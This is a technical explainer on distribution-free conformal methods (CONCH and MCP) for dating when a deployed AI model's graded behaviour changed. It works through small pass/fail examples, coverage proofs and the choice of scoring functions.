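# Dating a Change in a Deployed Model's Behaviour with Distribution-Free Confidence Sets

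## The problem of dating a change in a model's behaviour

Changepoint localization is the statistical problem of finding where, in an ordered series of observations, the process that produces them changed. For a deployed AI model, the observations are graded outputs, and the change may come from a new model version, an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request) or a fault in the provider's servers. Conformal methods, which rank the observed data among reshuffled copies of itself, produce a set of possible dates that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) introduced the first version that needs no assumption about the form of the data. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) followed with CONCH,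 which tends to give narrower sets.

Suppose a company uses a hosted model to turn its customers' questions into database queries. Each night a script sends the model some test questions, runs its queries and records whether each one passes. The pass rate was about 90 per cent in early June and 78 per cent in early August, and someone has to work out when it fell. Between those dates, the provider announced a new version, the company rewrote its system prompt, and an engineer replaced the software that looks up table names.

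### What the date is for

Knowing when the behaviour changed can help rule out some of these possible causes. If the pass rate fell before the company rewrote its prompt, the rewrite did not cause the fall. The date cannot prove that a release caused the fall, since something else may have changed on the same day. The date also determines how much old work needs checking. A fall in mid-July puts three weeks of customer reports in doubt, and a fall in mid-June puts seven. It also helps the company decide which change to roll back, since undoing the wrong one loses whatever that change improved and leaves the fault in place.

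A provider knows its own release dates, but users outside the company often do not, so they may need to infer them from test results. The general name of a model can stay the same for a long time while the model behind it changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and found only two that publish a list of which dated version each general name currently points to.

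Knowing when a company changed its system may not be enough to date a change in behaviour either. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to Claude Code, a programming assistant, took effect on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 and affected different users, so together they looked like one broad, uneven decline. Behaviour also does not always change on the day of a release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates one fault to 5 August 2025, when it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August then raised the share to as much as 16 per cent. A user who dated the decline to the end of August would have correctly dated the change in behaviour but placed the origin of the bug three weeks too late.

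An update can also hurt one use of a model and help another. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with four prompts for spotting toxic comments. Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy with the simplest prompt fell by 9.6 percentage points on one set of comments, while accuracy with a prompt that included two worked examples rose. A developer could not have learned from a release note for that update which of the two to expect.

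### Rerunning the old version

If the old version still runs, the team can check for a change more directly by sending both versions the same prompts today and grading the answers in the same way. If there are several versions, it can start with the middle one and halve the remaining candidates each time. The comparison holds everything else fixed and measures how far performance fell on the prompts the team cares about. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026. Its engineers reran evaluations with single lines of a system prompt removed, found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and reverted the prompt. The narrower set of evaluations they had run before release had shown no regression.

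Outsiders get this chance less often. Ma and colleagues tested five GPT-3.5 models in 2023, and OpenAI had already scheduled four of them for retirement in 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found only one hosting company, Replicate, that labels each deployed version with a fingerprint computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so that users can check whether today's model is the one they tested last month. Sometimes another host still offers an old version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. But another host may add its own content filter or run the model at a different numerical precision, so differences found in a rerun may come from the host rather than the model version.

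Some faults are also hard to reproduce. One of the August 2025 bugs appeared only with certain model configurations and when the servers processed requests in batches of certain sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, even with full access to its own systems, and rolled back the change on that model as a precaution.

The stored results are the main evidence left when a rerun is impossible, and they can show which versions to rerun first when reruns are expensive.

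### Detection, estimation and localization

These stored results form an evaluation log, a time-ordered record of a model's graded outputs, each with its prompt, response, grade and date. A line of the company's log might contain a question about overdue invoices, the query the model wrote, the grade "fail" and the date 4 July. The grader is the program, model or person that scores each response. Here it is the script that runs the query and checks the result.

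Detection methods test whether the log contains a change at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a model's parameters are the same at two separate times. If they differ, the change could have happened at any moment between those times. Frequent checks narrow the gap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services, with a flag whenever a test statistic rises far enough above its recent level. The flag marks when the evidence crossed a threshold, but the change itself may have happened earlier.

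Chance variation makes it hard to detect a change from a single surprising result. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report in *Test Before You Deploy* that a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one of them the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the provider's systems and may be right, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure could have been due to chance.

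Point estimation produces a single best guess at the date. The guess is easy to act on but does not show how wrong it might be. If the pass rate fell from 90 to 78 per cent, 10 July may fit the log only slightly better than 3 July or 19 July, and the provider's release and the company's prompt edit may both lie in that range.

Localization with a confidence set identifies the dates that the data cannot rule out. The confidence set consists of candidate positions, computed from the log, and contains the true position of the change with at least a stated probability, called its coverage. If the set ran from 3 to 19 July, the company could not yet choose between the two suspects. Hore and Ramdas point out that the statistical tests also differ. Detection tests the single hypothesis that nothing changed, whereas localization tests, for each candidate position separately, the hypothesis that the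 change happened exactly there.

### The single-change model

The log is a sequence of outputs X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. The changepoint ξ is the index of the last output before the distribution of the log changes. Some papers instead use the index of the first output after the change, which is ξ + 1. If outputs 1 to 10 come from a model that passes 90 per cent of the time and outputs 11 to 20 come from one that passes 78 per cent of the time, then ξ = 10. Each of these two stretches is a regime, a part of the log within which the distribution does not change.

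The conformal methods require the outputs within each regime to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. If one of three outputs is a failure, for example, it must be equally likely to come first, second or third. Outputs from independent tests with a constant chance of passing are exchangeable. So are outputs from questions drawn in random order, without repeats, from a fixed list, although these are not independent, because each draw changes which questions remain. Outputs in a log whose questions grow harder from week to week are not exchangeable.

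The full model of Hore and Ramdas is then short. The outputs up to ξ are exchangeable, the outputs after ξ are exchangeable, the two stretches are independent of each other, and a single output has a different distribution before and after. Nothing restricts what an output is. It can be a pass or a fail, a score from 1 to 5, or the text of the response. The aim is a set C with

P(ξ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

for every possible position ξ and every pair of distributions that fits the model. The user picks α, the tolerated rate of error; α = 0.05 gives 95 per cent coverage. A guarantee of this kind is distribution-free, since it holds whatever the two distributions are.

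### From tests to a set of dates

Such a confidence set is built from p-values. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define a p-value as the probability that a chosen test statistic would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the model were correct, including the hypothesis under test. A small p-value means the data would be unusual under those assumptions.

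A very clean log shows the idea. Suppose the company ran one test a day from 1 to 20 July, and the model passed the first ten and failed the last ten. Take the candidate ξ = 12. If the change really came after the twelfth output, the first twelve outputs belong to one regime and every order of them was equally likely. They contain ten passes and two failures, and in the log both failures come last. There are 66 ways to place two failures among twelve positions, and only one puts them both at the end. As the test statistic, add up the positions of all the failures, so that later failures give a larger total. The outputs after the twelfth are all failures, so reordering them changes nothing, and the p-value is 1/66, or about 0.015. The same count works for every other candidate:

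| Candidate ξ | Outputs up to the candidate | Outputs after it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 passes | 3 passes, then 10 failures | 1/286 ≈ 0.003 |
| 8 | 8 passes | 2 passes, then 10 failures | 1/66 ≈ 0.015 |
| 9 | 9 passes | 1 pass, then 10 failures | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 |
| 10 | 10 passes | 10 failures | 1 |
| 11 | 10 passes, then 1 failure | 9 failures | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 |
| 12 | 10 passes, then 2 failures | 8 failures | 1/66 ≈ 0.015 |
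| 13 | 10 passes, then 3 failures | 7 failures | 1/286 ≈ 0.003 |

Candidates further out have even smaller p-values. Rejecting every candidate whose p-value is at most 0.05 leaves 9, 10 and 11, which form a 95 per cent confidence set. The set places the change between the test of 9 July and the test of 12 July, so a release on 11 July remains a possible cause, while a prompt edit on 15 July does not. For a single estimate, Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest the candidate with the largest p-value, which here is 10.

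The set has the right coverage because it misses the true changepoint only if the test of that candidate rejects it, and a valid test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. The company tests nineteen candidates, but only one is the true changepoint, so it needs no correction for the number of tests. A higher confidence level widens the set, which contains only 10 at 90 per cent but runs from 8 to 12 at 99 per cent. Even this perfectly sharp switch leaves three candidates at 95 per cent, because a single failure among eleven outputs comes last by chance one time in eleven. A fall from 90 to 78 per cent is far less sharp, so its set will be much wider.

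The model also assumes that a change occurred. If none did, the outputs are exchangeable across the whole log, and therefore on each side of any split, so each candidate survives its test with probability at least 95 per cent. The company's confidence set would then contain most of the log. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow for this case by adding the final index n as a candidate that stands for "no change"; if it survives, there may have been no change.

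If a company computes 95 per cent confidence sets for many incidents, and the assumptions hold each time, on average at least 95 per cent of the sets will contain the true changepoint. This does not mean that the set of 9 to 11 July has a 95 per cent chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misreading and similar errors to be widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

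Older confidence intervals for changepoints suit evaluation logs poorly. Parametric intervals assume a formula for the data, such as a bell curve whose mean shifts, which is hard to defend for rubric scores and harder for free text. Asymptotic intervals are guaranteed only in the limit of a very long log, and small samples cause problems even in the easier task of putting error bars on a pass rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that standard 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. When a model passes every question, the standard interval shrinks to a single point.

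Without the formula, the company still has to make assumptions. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions used to compute it, and that a small one does not show which is wrong. In the July log, a p-value of 0.015 for 12 July may mean that the change came on another day. It may also mean that the questions had been getting harder since the start of the month. The order of the outputs would then never have been arbitrary, and the test could reject the true date as well as false ones.

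## How the confidence set is built

The test of the July log used one statistic, the sum of the failures' positions, and arrangements counted by hand. CONCH uses the same logic but works with any statistic the user chooses.

### The procedure

The user supplies a log X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), a tolerated error rate α and a plausibility score. The plausibility score is a rule that turns a log and a candidate index t into a number Sₜ(X), where a larger number means that t fits better as the changepoint. For each t from 1 to n − 1, the algorithm of Hore and Ramdas then goes through five steps:

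1. Compute the score Sₜ(X) of the log in its real order.
2. Reshuffle the outputs up to t among themselves, and the outputs after t among themselves, without moving any output across t. Such a reshuffle is a split permutation.
3. Compute the same score for every log that a split permutation can produce.
4. Let the p-value pₜ be the share of these reshuffles that score no higher than the real log.
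5. Keep t in the confidence set if pₜ is greater than α.

Write Πₜ for the collection of all split permutations at t, π(X) for the log after the reshuffle π, and # for "the number of". The p-value and the confidence set are then

pₜ = #{π in Πₜ : Sₜ(π(X)) ≤ Sₜ(X)} / #Πₜ

C = {t : pₜ > α}

A small pₜ means that t looks less plausible in the real order than in almost any other order of the same outputs. With candidate 12 in the July log, the real order puts both failures at the end of the left side, so 10 fits better than 12. Most reshuffles scatter those two failures among the passes, so 10 loses its advantage and 12 scores higher than in the real order. If 12 were the true changepoint, the real order would be unlikely to give it such a low score.

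### A log of eight outputs

As a small example, suppose the log of eight outputs is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. Suppose also that the company guesses the pass rate fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

The likelihood at t is the probability of this exact log if the first t outputs each pass with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. At t = 4 each of the eight observed results has probability 0.9, so the likelihood is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At t = 3 the fourth output, a pass, has probability 0.1, so the likelihood falls to 0.9⁷ × 0.1, or about 0.048. The plausibility score is the likelihood at t divided by the likelihood at the best-fitting split. For the real log the best-fitting split is 4, so candidate 4 scores 1 and candidate 3 scores 1/9. Hore and Ramdas use the logarithm of this ratio, which gives the same p-values because they depend only on how the scores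 rank.

Take candidate 3. The left side holds three passes, and reordering them changes nothing. The right side holds one pass and four failures, and the pass can stand in any of five places:

| Log after the reshuffle (cut after the third output) | Best-fitting split | Score of candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 / 1 0 0 0 0 (the real order) | 4 | 1/9 |
| 1 1 1 / 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 and 5, tied | 1 |
| 1 1 1 / 0 0 1 0 0 | 3 | 1 |
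| 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |

Only the real order scores 1/9 or less, so the p-value is 1/5. Counting all 3! × 5! = 720 split permutations gives the same p-value, because each of the five arrangements occurs 144 times.

The other candidates work in the same way. For candidate 2, the right side holds two passes and four failures, which have 15 possible orders. Only the real one puts both passes directly after the cut, where they make 4 fit 81 times better than 2. The full results are:

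| Candidate t | Distinct arrangements | Score in the real order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1/729 | 1/35 ≈ 0.029 |
| 2 | 15 | 1/81 | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/9 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/9 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 1/81 | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 |
| 7 | 35 | 1/729 | 1/35 ≈ 0.029 |

At α = 0.10, the p-values of candidates 3, 4 and 5 exceed the threshold, so these candidates form the 90 per cent confidence set. At α = 0.05, the p-values of candidates 2 and 6 also exceed the threshold, so the 95 per cent set is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

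### Candidates that no score can exclude

The real order always counts as one of the reshuffles, so a candidate with N distinct arrangements has a p-value of at least 1/N. Candidate 3 has five arrangements, so its p-value is at least 0.2 under any plausibility score, and every 90 per cent set computed from this log includes it. Candidate 4 has only one arrangement, so its p-value is always 1.

To exclude a candidate at 95 per cent, there must be at least 20 distinct arrangements of the log around it. A pass/fail log has too few where each side is nearly uniform, which happens close to a clean switch. This is why even the perfect switch in July left three candidates in the confidence set. Finer grades give more arrangements. If all eight outputs had different scores, candidate 4 would have 4! × 4! = 576 arrangements instead of one, and the data could in principle count against it. Adding failures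 at the end of the log makes candidate 3 easier to exclude, because the single pass after it can then occupy more positions. With fifteen more failures, that pass would have 20 possible positions, and candidate 3 would be only just excluded at 95 per cent. Adding passes at the start does not help, because reordering passes among themselves produces no new arrangements.

### Why the coverage holds

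Suppose t is the true changepoint. The outputs up to t are exchangeable, so every order of them is equally likely, and the same is true of the outputs after t. Because the two sides are independent, every combination of a left order and a right order is also equally likely. Given the contents of each side, the real log is therefore a uniform random draw from its split permutations.

We score all these reshuffles and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The list would be the same whichever reshuffle had been the real log, because reshuffling a reshuffle gives the same collection. The real score is therefore a random entry in a fixed list, and its p-value is the share of entries at or below it. At most a share α of the entries can have a p-value of α or less, and ties only raise p-values, so the test rejects the true changepoint with probability at most α. *Distribution-free root cause analysis*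 (2026), which takes CONCH as background for a more general method, explains this by noting that split permutations at the true changepoint leave the score's distribution unchanged.

The argument holds whatever the outputs are and however poor the score is. If the company's guess of 0.9 and 0.1 is badly wrong, the set may be wide, but it still contains the true changepoint at the stated rate.

As a check, suppose the change in the eight-output log came after the sixth output, and the first six outputs included four passes and two failures. Those six outputs have 15 equally likely orders. Candidate 6 gets a p-value of 1 in nine of them, 6/15 in five, and 1/15 in one. The 90 per cent set misses the true changepoint only in that last order, so its miss rate is 6.7 per cent, below the 10 per cent the user allowed. That order is four passes followed by two failures, which is the order in the log.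 The set {3, 4, 5} might therefore be one of the misses, and there is no way to tell from the log.

The gap between 6.7 and 10 per cent arises because the grades are coarse and allow few possible p-values. Hore and Ramdas describe a randomized version that closes the gap by multiplying the number of reshuffles that tie with the real log by a random number between 0 and 1. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α. On this log, though, the 90 per cent version would sometimes drop good candidates depending only on the random number. It would drop candidate 3 half the time and candidate 4, which fits perfectly, one time in ten. A company that has to explain its date to a provider will probably prefer the non-randomized version.

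### Using a random sample of reshuffles

The number of split permutations grows too fast to list them. For candidate 12 in the July log it is 12! × 8!, about 19 trillion. Those collapse into 66 arrangements because the outputs are only passes and failures, but a log of texts or detailed scores offers no such shortcut. Hore and Ramdas therefore draw M split permutations at random for each candidate and compute

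p̂ₜ = (1 + the number of random reshuffles that score no higher than the real log) / (M + 1)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real log itself, and the guarantee fails without it. If t is the true changepoint and no scores tie, the real log has a 1/10 chance of scoring lowest among itself and nine random reshuffles. When it does, the uncorrected p-value is 0/9 = 0, so the test would reject t 10 per cent of the time, however small α is. With the correction, the p-value in that case is 1/10, so a 95 per cent set keeps t.

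The corrected version has coverage of at least 1 − α for every M, by almost the same argument. At the true changepoint, the real log and the M random reshuffles are interchangeable, so the rank of the real score among the M + 1 scores is random. A small M makes the set less precise, and with fewer than 19 reshuffles no p-value can be as low as 0.05, so the 95 per cent set contains the whole log. Hore and Ramdas use 300 in most of their experiments, so a candidate drops out of the 95 per cent set if at most 14 of the 300 reshuffles score no higher than the real log. They also checked the coverage on simulated logs of normally distributed data whose mean shifted, with 500 reshuffles per candidate and 500 logs for each setting. Coverage stayed close to the 90 per cent target for all four scores they tried, and was somewhat above it for some.

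Two analysts with the same log can still get slightly different sets because the reshuffles are random. Candidate 2 in the eight-output log has an exact p-value of 1/15 and belongs in the 95 per cent set, but it would drop out in about one run in ten with 300 reshuffles and practically never with 10,000. For a log of 1,000 outputs, Hore and Ramdas's bound implies that about 13,000 reshuffles per candidate bring all the p-values to within roughly 0.02 of their exact values, with 95 per cent probability. It makes sense to fix the number of reshuffles and the random seed before looking at any result, so that an analyst can't rerun the procedure until an inconvenient date drops out.

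Reusing the best-fitting split from the real log can also break the guarantee. The score in the example compares t with the best-fitting split, so the program has to find that split again in every reshuffled log. If it reuses the split from the real log, it compares the real order with a split chosen to fit that order, but compares the reshuffled orders with a split chosen for a different one. The real order then scores too low too often, even when t is the true changepoint. Hore and Ramdas offer a variant that needs less computation and avoids this problem by finding the split on one part of the log and testing the candidates on the rest.

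### Scores that do not depend on order

CONCH returns every candidate if the plausibility score is the pass rate before t minus the pass rate after it. This happens even though the score seems to be highest in the right place. In the eight-output log, it is 1 at candidate 4 and only 4/7 at candidate 1.

A split permutation never changes which outputs lie on each side of t, so the pass rates before and after t are the same in every reshuffle. All the reshuffles therefore tie with the real log, and every p-value is 1. CONCH compares each candidate's score in the real order with the same candidate's score in other orders, so a useful score has to change when the outputs on one side change places. It doesn't help that the score ranks candidate 4 above candidate 1, because CONCH never compares candidates with each other. One repair is to give more weight to outputs near t when taking the two averages.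 The likelihood score already meets the requirement because the best-fitting split moves when the outputs are reordered.

### Universality

Since any plausibility score gives valid coverage, CONCH is a large family of methods. Hore and Ramdas prove that it includes every rule that turns a log into a set of candidates and has coverage of at least 1 − α whenever the two sides are exchangeable and independent. For each such rule, some plausibility score makes CONCH return the same set as the rule on every log.

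For the proof, let candidate t's score be 1 if the rule includes t and 0 if it does not. If the rule includes t for the real log, no reshuffle can score higher, so the p-value is 1 and CONCH keeps t. If the rule leaves t out, the p-value is the share of reshuffles for which the rule also leaves t out, so CONCH leaves t out too if this share is at most α. Suppose a log is picked at random from all the reshuffles. It is exchangeable on each side of t, so the rule's guarantee applies to it. The probability that the rule leaves out t, which equals this share, is therefore at most α.

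The proof works only because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including that of an artificial machine nobody expects to meet.

The theorem extends the limits of CONCH to every rule that has the same guarantee and always gives the same set for the same log. In the eight-output log, CONCH cannot exclude any of candidates 2 to 6 at 95 per cent, whatever score it uses, because each has fewer than 20 arrangements. The smallest set that any of these rules could return is therefore {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. A rule that uses random numbers, such as CONCH with a small sample of reshuffles, can occasionally drop one of the five.

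Methods that assume more can give smaller sets. Suppose the company knew that its outputs were independent and that the pass rates were 0.9 and 0.1. It could then calculate how often a true changepoint at 2 would score as low as 1/81, which is about 1.2 per cent of the time. The figure for candidate 6 is the same by symmetry, and the figures for candidates 3 and 5 are about 20 per cent, so the 95 per cent set shrinks to {3, 4, 5}. This set has two fewer candidates than {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, but it would have no guarantee if the assumed rates were wrong, while the larger set would keep its guarantee.

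The theorem does not make every version of CONCH a good one. A score that records only whether t is the best-fitting split is a natural way to turn a single best guess into a confidence set, but it ignores how badly the distant candidates fit. On the eight-output log, it gives candidates 1 to 7 the p-values 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the 90 per cent set includes every candidate. The theorem also covers only methods whose guarantee relies on exchangeability on each side of the change.

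### MCP, the earlier method

Both conformal methods have been called CONCH. Dandapanthula and Ramdas used that name for their algorithm in a version of the earlier paper dated 4 August 2025 and titled *Conformal changepoint localization*. By October 2025, Hore and Ramdas were using the same title and name for the method with split permutations. Dandapanthula and Ramdas published their paper in 2026 under a new title and renamed the algorithm MCP, after its matrix of conformal p-values. A reader who finds "CONCH" in text or code from 2025 should check which algorithm it refers to.

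MCP also tests each candidate t separately, but it works through each side one output at a time. On the left it starts at X₁ and moves towards t. At the r-th output it gives each of the first r outputs a number κ, for instance how much more probable that output would be after the change than before it. It then computes where the newest output ranks:

pᵣ = (the number of the first r outputs with a larger κ + θ × the number with the same κ) / r

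The newest output counts among those with the same κ, and θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. On the right side, MCP does the same, starting at Xₙ and moving back towards t. This produces n ranks for each candidate, and the ranks for all candidates form the matrix.

If the outputs up to t are exchangeable, the newest of r outputs is equally likely to take any rank among them, whatever order the earlier ones came in. The ranks are then independent and, when scaled, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the change came before t, the outputs from after the change come last among those up to t, and their ranks tend to cluster at one end.

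MCP tests for such bunching with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the share of ranks below a level and the level itself. If 60 per cent of the ranks lie below 0.3, for example, the gap at that level is 0.3. MCP multiplies the largest gap by the square root of the number of outputs on that side and compares the result with simulations in which the ranks are evenly spread. Since the ranks have the same distribution for all exchangeable data, one set of simulations works for every log of the same length.

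Each candidate now has a left p-value and a right p-value, and at least one should be small if the candidate is false. If the two p-values are independent, Dandapanthula and Ramdas combine them as 1 − (1 − m)², where m is the smaller one. If the score for one side also uses data from the other, the p-values may be dependent, so Dandapanthula and Ramdas use the Bonferroni correction instead, which doubles the smaller p-value, up to a maximum of 1. The two rules usually give similar results. For example, p-values of 0.02 and 0.60 give 0.0396 under the first rule and 0.04 under the second. As in CONCH, the candidate stays in the set if the combined p-value exceeds α.

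This example tests candidate 6 on the eight-output log, with κ higher for a failure than for a pass. The first four outputs are passes, so their ranks are random numbers between 0 and 1. The fifth output is the first failure. None of the first five outputs has a higher κ, and it ties only with itself, so its rank lies between 0 and 1/5. The sixth is also a failure and ties with the fifth, so its rank lies between 0 and 1/3. Two low values among six are usually not unusual enough to exclude candidate 6 from the confidence set.

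The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic also ignores the order of the ranks within each side. A run of low ranks at the end of the left side, which a change late in that side would produce, counts the same as low ranks scattered throughout it. This may be one reason MCP tends to give wider sets than CONCH, whose score can use the order of the whole sequence.

### When nothing changed

CONCH assumes that a change occurred. If the log contains no change, each candidate stays in the confidence set with probability at least 1 − α, so for a log of 500 outputs, a 95 per cent set will contain on average at least 474 of the 499 candidates.

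An unchanged log loses at most 5 per cent of its candidates on average, so at most one unchanged log in ten can lose half of them or more. A set that covers a small part of the log is therefore fair evidence that something changed, though not proof. The candidate with the largest p-value is not evidence of a change. With the example's likelihood score, the best-fitting split always has a p-value of 1, because no reshuffle can score higher than a perfect fit. The log 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 shows no sign of a change, yet candidates 1, 3, 5 and 7 all have p-values of 1. The others have p-values of 0.875 or more, so the set contains all seven.

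The August 2025 version of MCP did not include n, the candidate for "no change". Dandapanthula and Ramdas warned that its confidence set was not valid for an unchanged log and suggested testing for a change first. The later version tests n by putting the entire log on the left side. If nothing changed, the set contains n with probability at least 1 − α.

In simulated logs of 500 outputs with no change, the 95 per cent sets were 476 positions wide on average. Another simulation tested the "no change" candidate at an error rate of 1 per cent. The sets wrongly excluded it for 0.9 per cent of 1,000 unchanged logs and correctly excluded it for all 1,000 logs that contained a change. Those changed logs had 1,000 outputs each and a shift of two standard deviations, whereas a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 78 per cent is a shift of only about a third of a standard deviation. In a short log with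 so small a change, the "no change" candidate would often stay in the set.

A user of CONCH can add the same candidate, "no change", by reshuffling the whole log without a cut. Suppose its score is low when some split fits the log very well. Of the 70 possible orders of four passes and four failures, only the log's own order, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, lets a split fit all eight outputs. The p-value of "no change" is 1/70, or about 0.014, so the 95 per cent set excludes it and remains {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Adding this candidate preserves the coverage guarantee as long as the company always reports the set. If the company reports a date only when the set excludes "no change", it selects the logs that look most changed, and the guarantee does not cover those logs without a correction.

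## Choosing the score, and how narrow the set can be

Coverage holds for every plausibility score, so the choice of score affects only how wide the set is. The effect can be large. Hore and Ramdas simulated a log of 1,000 normally distributed outputs whose mean rose by two standard deviations after output 400. They ran CONCH on it with several scores, and ran MCP with exact knowledge of both distributions:

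| Method and score | 95 per cent set | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, exact likelihood ratio | 362 to 432 | 71 |
| CONCH, weighted means | 385 to 408 | 24 |
| CONCH, likelihood ratio | 397, 398 and 400 | 3 |

CONCH returned the same three candidates whether the likelihood ratio came from the true distributions, from bell curves fitted to the log, or from a smoothed histogram, which assumes no formula for the distributions.

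The coverage check described earlier also included weaker shifts, down to half a standard deviation in each direction from zero, and coverage still held. A weak signal therefore widens the confidence set but does not reduce its coverage.

### The best possible score

Suppose the change really happened at position r, and CONCH is testing another candidate, t. The best score for t is the one most likely to exclude it. Hore and Ramdas prove that this is a likelihood ratio:

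s(X) = (probability of the log if the change is at t) / (probability of the log if the change is at r)

Write f₀(x) for the probability of an output x before the change and f₁(x) for its probability afterwards. Outputs that lie before both positions, or after both, contribute the same factor to the top and the bottom, so they cancel. If t is earlier than r, this leaves

ln s(X) = the sum of ln(f₁(Xᵢ) / f₀(Xᵢ)) over the outputs from t + 1 to r

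Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the output is under one regime than the other. Only outputs that fall in the new regime under t and in the old regime under r contribute a term.

The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the best test between two fully specified hypotheses at a given error rate. That test rejects the first hypothesis for the data that are most probable under the second relative to the first. With the contents of each side of t fixed, all reshuffles are equally probable if the change is at t, while those with a low s(X) are more probable than others if it is at r. CONCH rejects t when the real order scores among the lowest, so ranking the orders by s(X) gives the best test.

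Each candidate's p-value depends only on that candidate's score, so using this ratio for every t, with r set to the true changepoint, gives the smallest possible set on average. The theorem assumes independent outputs and the randomized version of CONCH. Dandapanthula and Ramdas earlier proved a similar lemma for MCP, where the best κ for an output is also a likelihood ratio.

If the pass rate in a pass/fail log fell, the log of the optimal score, ln s(X), decreases by a fixed amount each time a pass replaces a failure in the disputed stretch. Ranking the reshuffles by s(X) is therefore the same as ranking them by the number of passes in that stretch, whatever the two pass rates are. The confidence set excludes an early candidate if the outputs just after it contain more passes than a random reshuffle would usually put there.

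Nobody can compute this score in practice, because it uses the true changepoint. The likelihood score in the eight-output example compares t with the best-fitting split instead. That split is usually close to the true one, but finding it requires f₀ and f₁, or estimates of them. The pass rates matter again here, because a poor guess at them can move the best-fitting split.

Keeping the score as detailed as possible also helps. Hore and Ramdas show that rounding a score, or sorting it into a few categories, can only add candidates to the set.

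### Scores for real logs

The weighted mean difference is the simplest usable score. It is the absolute difference between the average outputs on each side of t, with outputs near t given more weight. One suggested weight for output i is 1 − |i − t|/n.

In the eight-output log 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the right side of candidate 3 holds one pass and four failures. Their weights are 7/8, 6/8, 5/8, 4/8 and 3/8, which add up to 25/8. The pass comes first, so the weighted average is 7/25, or 0.28, and the score is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Moving the pass further right gives scores of 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. The real order again scores lowest of the five arrangements, so the p-value is 1/5, as it was with the likelihood score.

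This score detects only changes in the average. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an example from a phone's motion sensor. The wearer walks upstairs for 400 readings and then stands still for 600. The average reading on one axis changes by only 0.003, although the readings look quite different. Using a likelihood ratio estimated from smoothed histograms, MCP still placed the change between 376 and 444. The same problem would arise if a model's answers became more erratic while its average grade stayed the same.

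The likelihood ratio can be learned by estimating f₀ from the outputs before t and f₁ from those after it. For pass/fail grades the estimates are the two pass rates, so the company with the database queries would not have to guess that the rate fell from 90 to 78 per cent. The score of t is the log-likelihood of the whole log with the rates fitted at t, minus its log-likelihood with the rates fitted at the best-fitting split.

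When the outputs are texts, a classifier can estimate ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)). If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new responses to give the probability g(x) that a response x is new, the estimate is its log-odds, ln(g(x) / (1 − g(x))). A response that the classifier rates 80 per cent likely to be new contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. If the training data contained three times as many old responses as new ones, each value would need ln 3 added to it.

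The company could train such a classifier on responses from May, before any of the suspected changes, and from September, after all of them, then use it to date the change in the log from June to August. If the company has no labelled examples, it can sort the logged responses into two groups by similarity, ignoring their order, and estimate a distribution for each group. A general classifier can also help when nobody knows what kind of change to look for. Dandapanthula and Ramdas find the most common label on each side of t and take the ratio of the classifier's probabilities for those two labels.

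Outputs known to come from before or after the change can also help, when added to the start or end of the log respectively. In an experiment with 1,000 images of handwritten digits that changed from 3s to 7s after the 400th, MCP returned a set from 374 to 423. With 100 extra images from before the change, the set was 384 to 407. Adding another 100 from after the change gave 390 to 412, only one candidate fewer. A company usually has plenty of old outputs, so it can get most of this benefit before it knows what the new behaviour looks like.

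### Learning the score from the log itself

If the score is learned from the order of the log, the program must refit it for every reshuffle. With 1,000 outputs and 300 reshuffles per candidate, that is about 300,000 fits. Fitting two pass rates takes almost no time, but training a text classifier that many times is impractical.

CONCH-SPLIT, the variant with sample splitting, needs only one fit. For example, it can learn the score and the reference split from the odd-numbered outputs, then run CONCH on the even-numbered ones with both held fixed. The two parts should alternate so that each covers the whole period, and the user has to choose the division without looking at the results. Coverage holds for any score learned from the first part, because that score is fixed when CONCH runs on the second.

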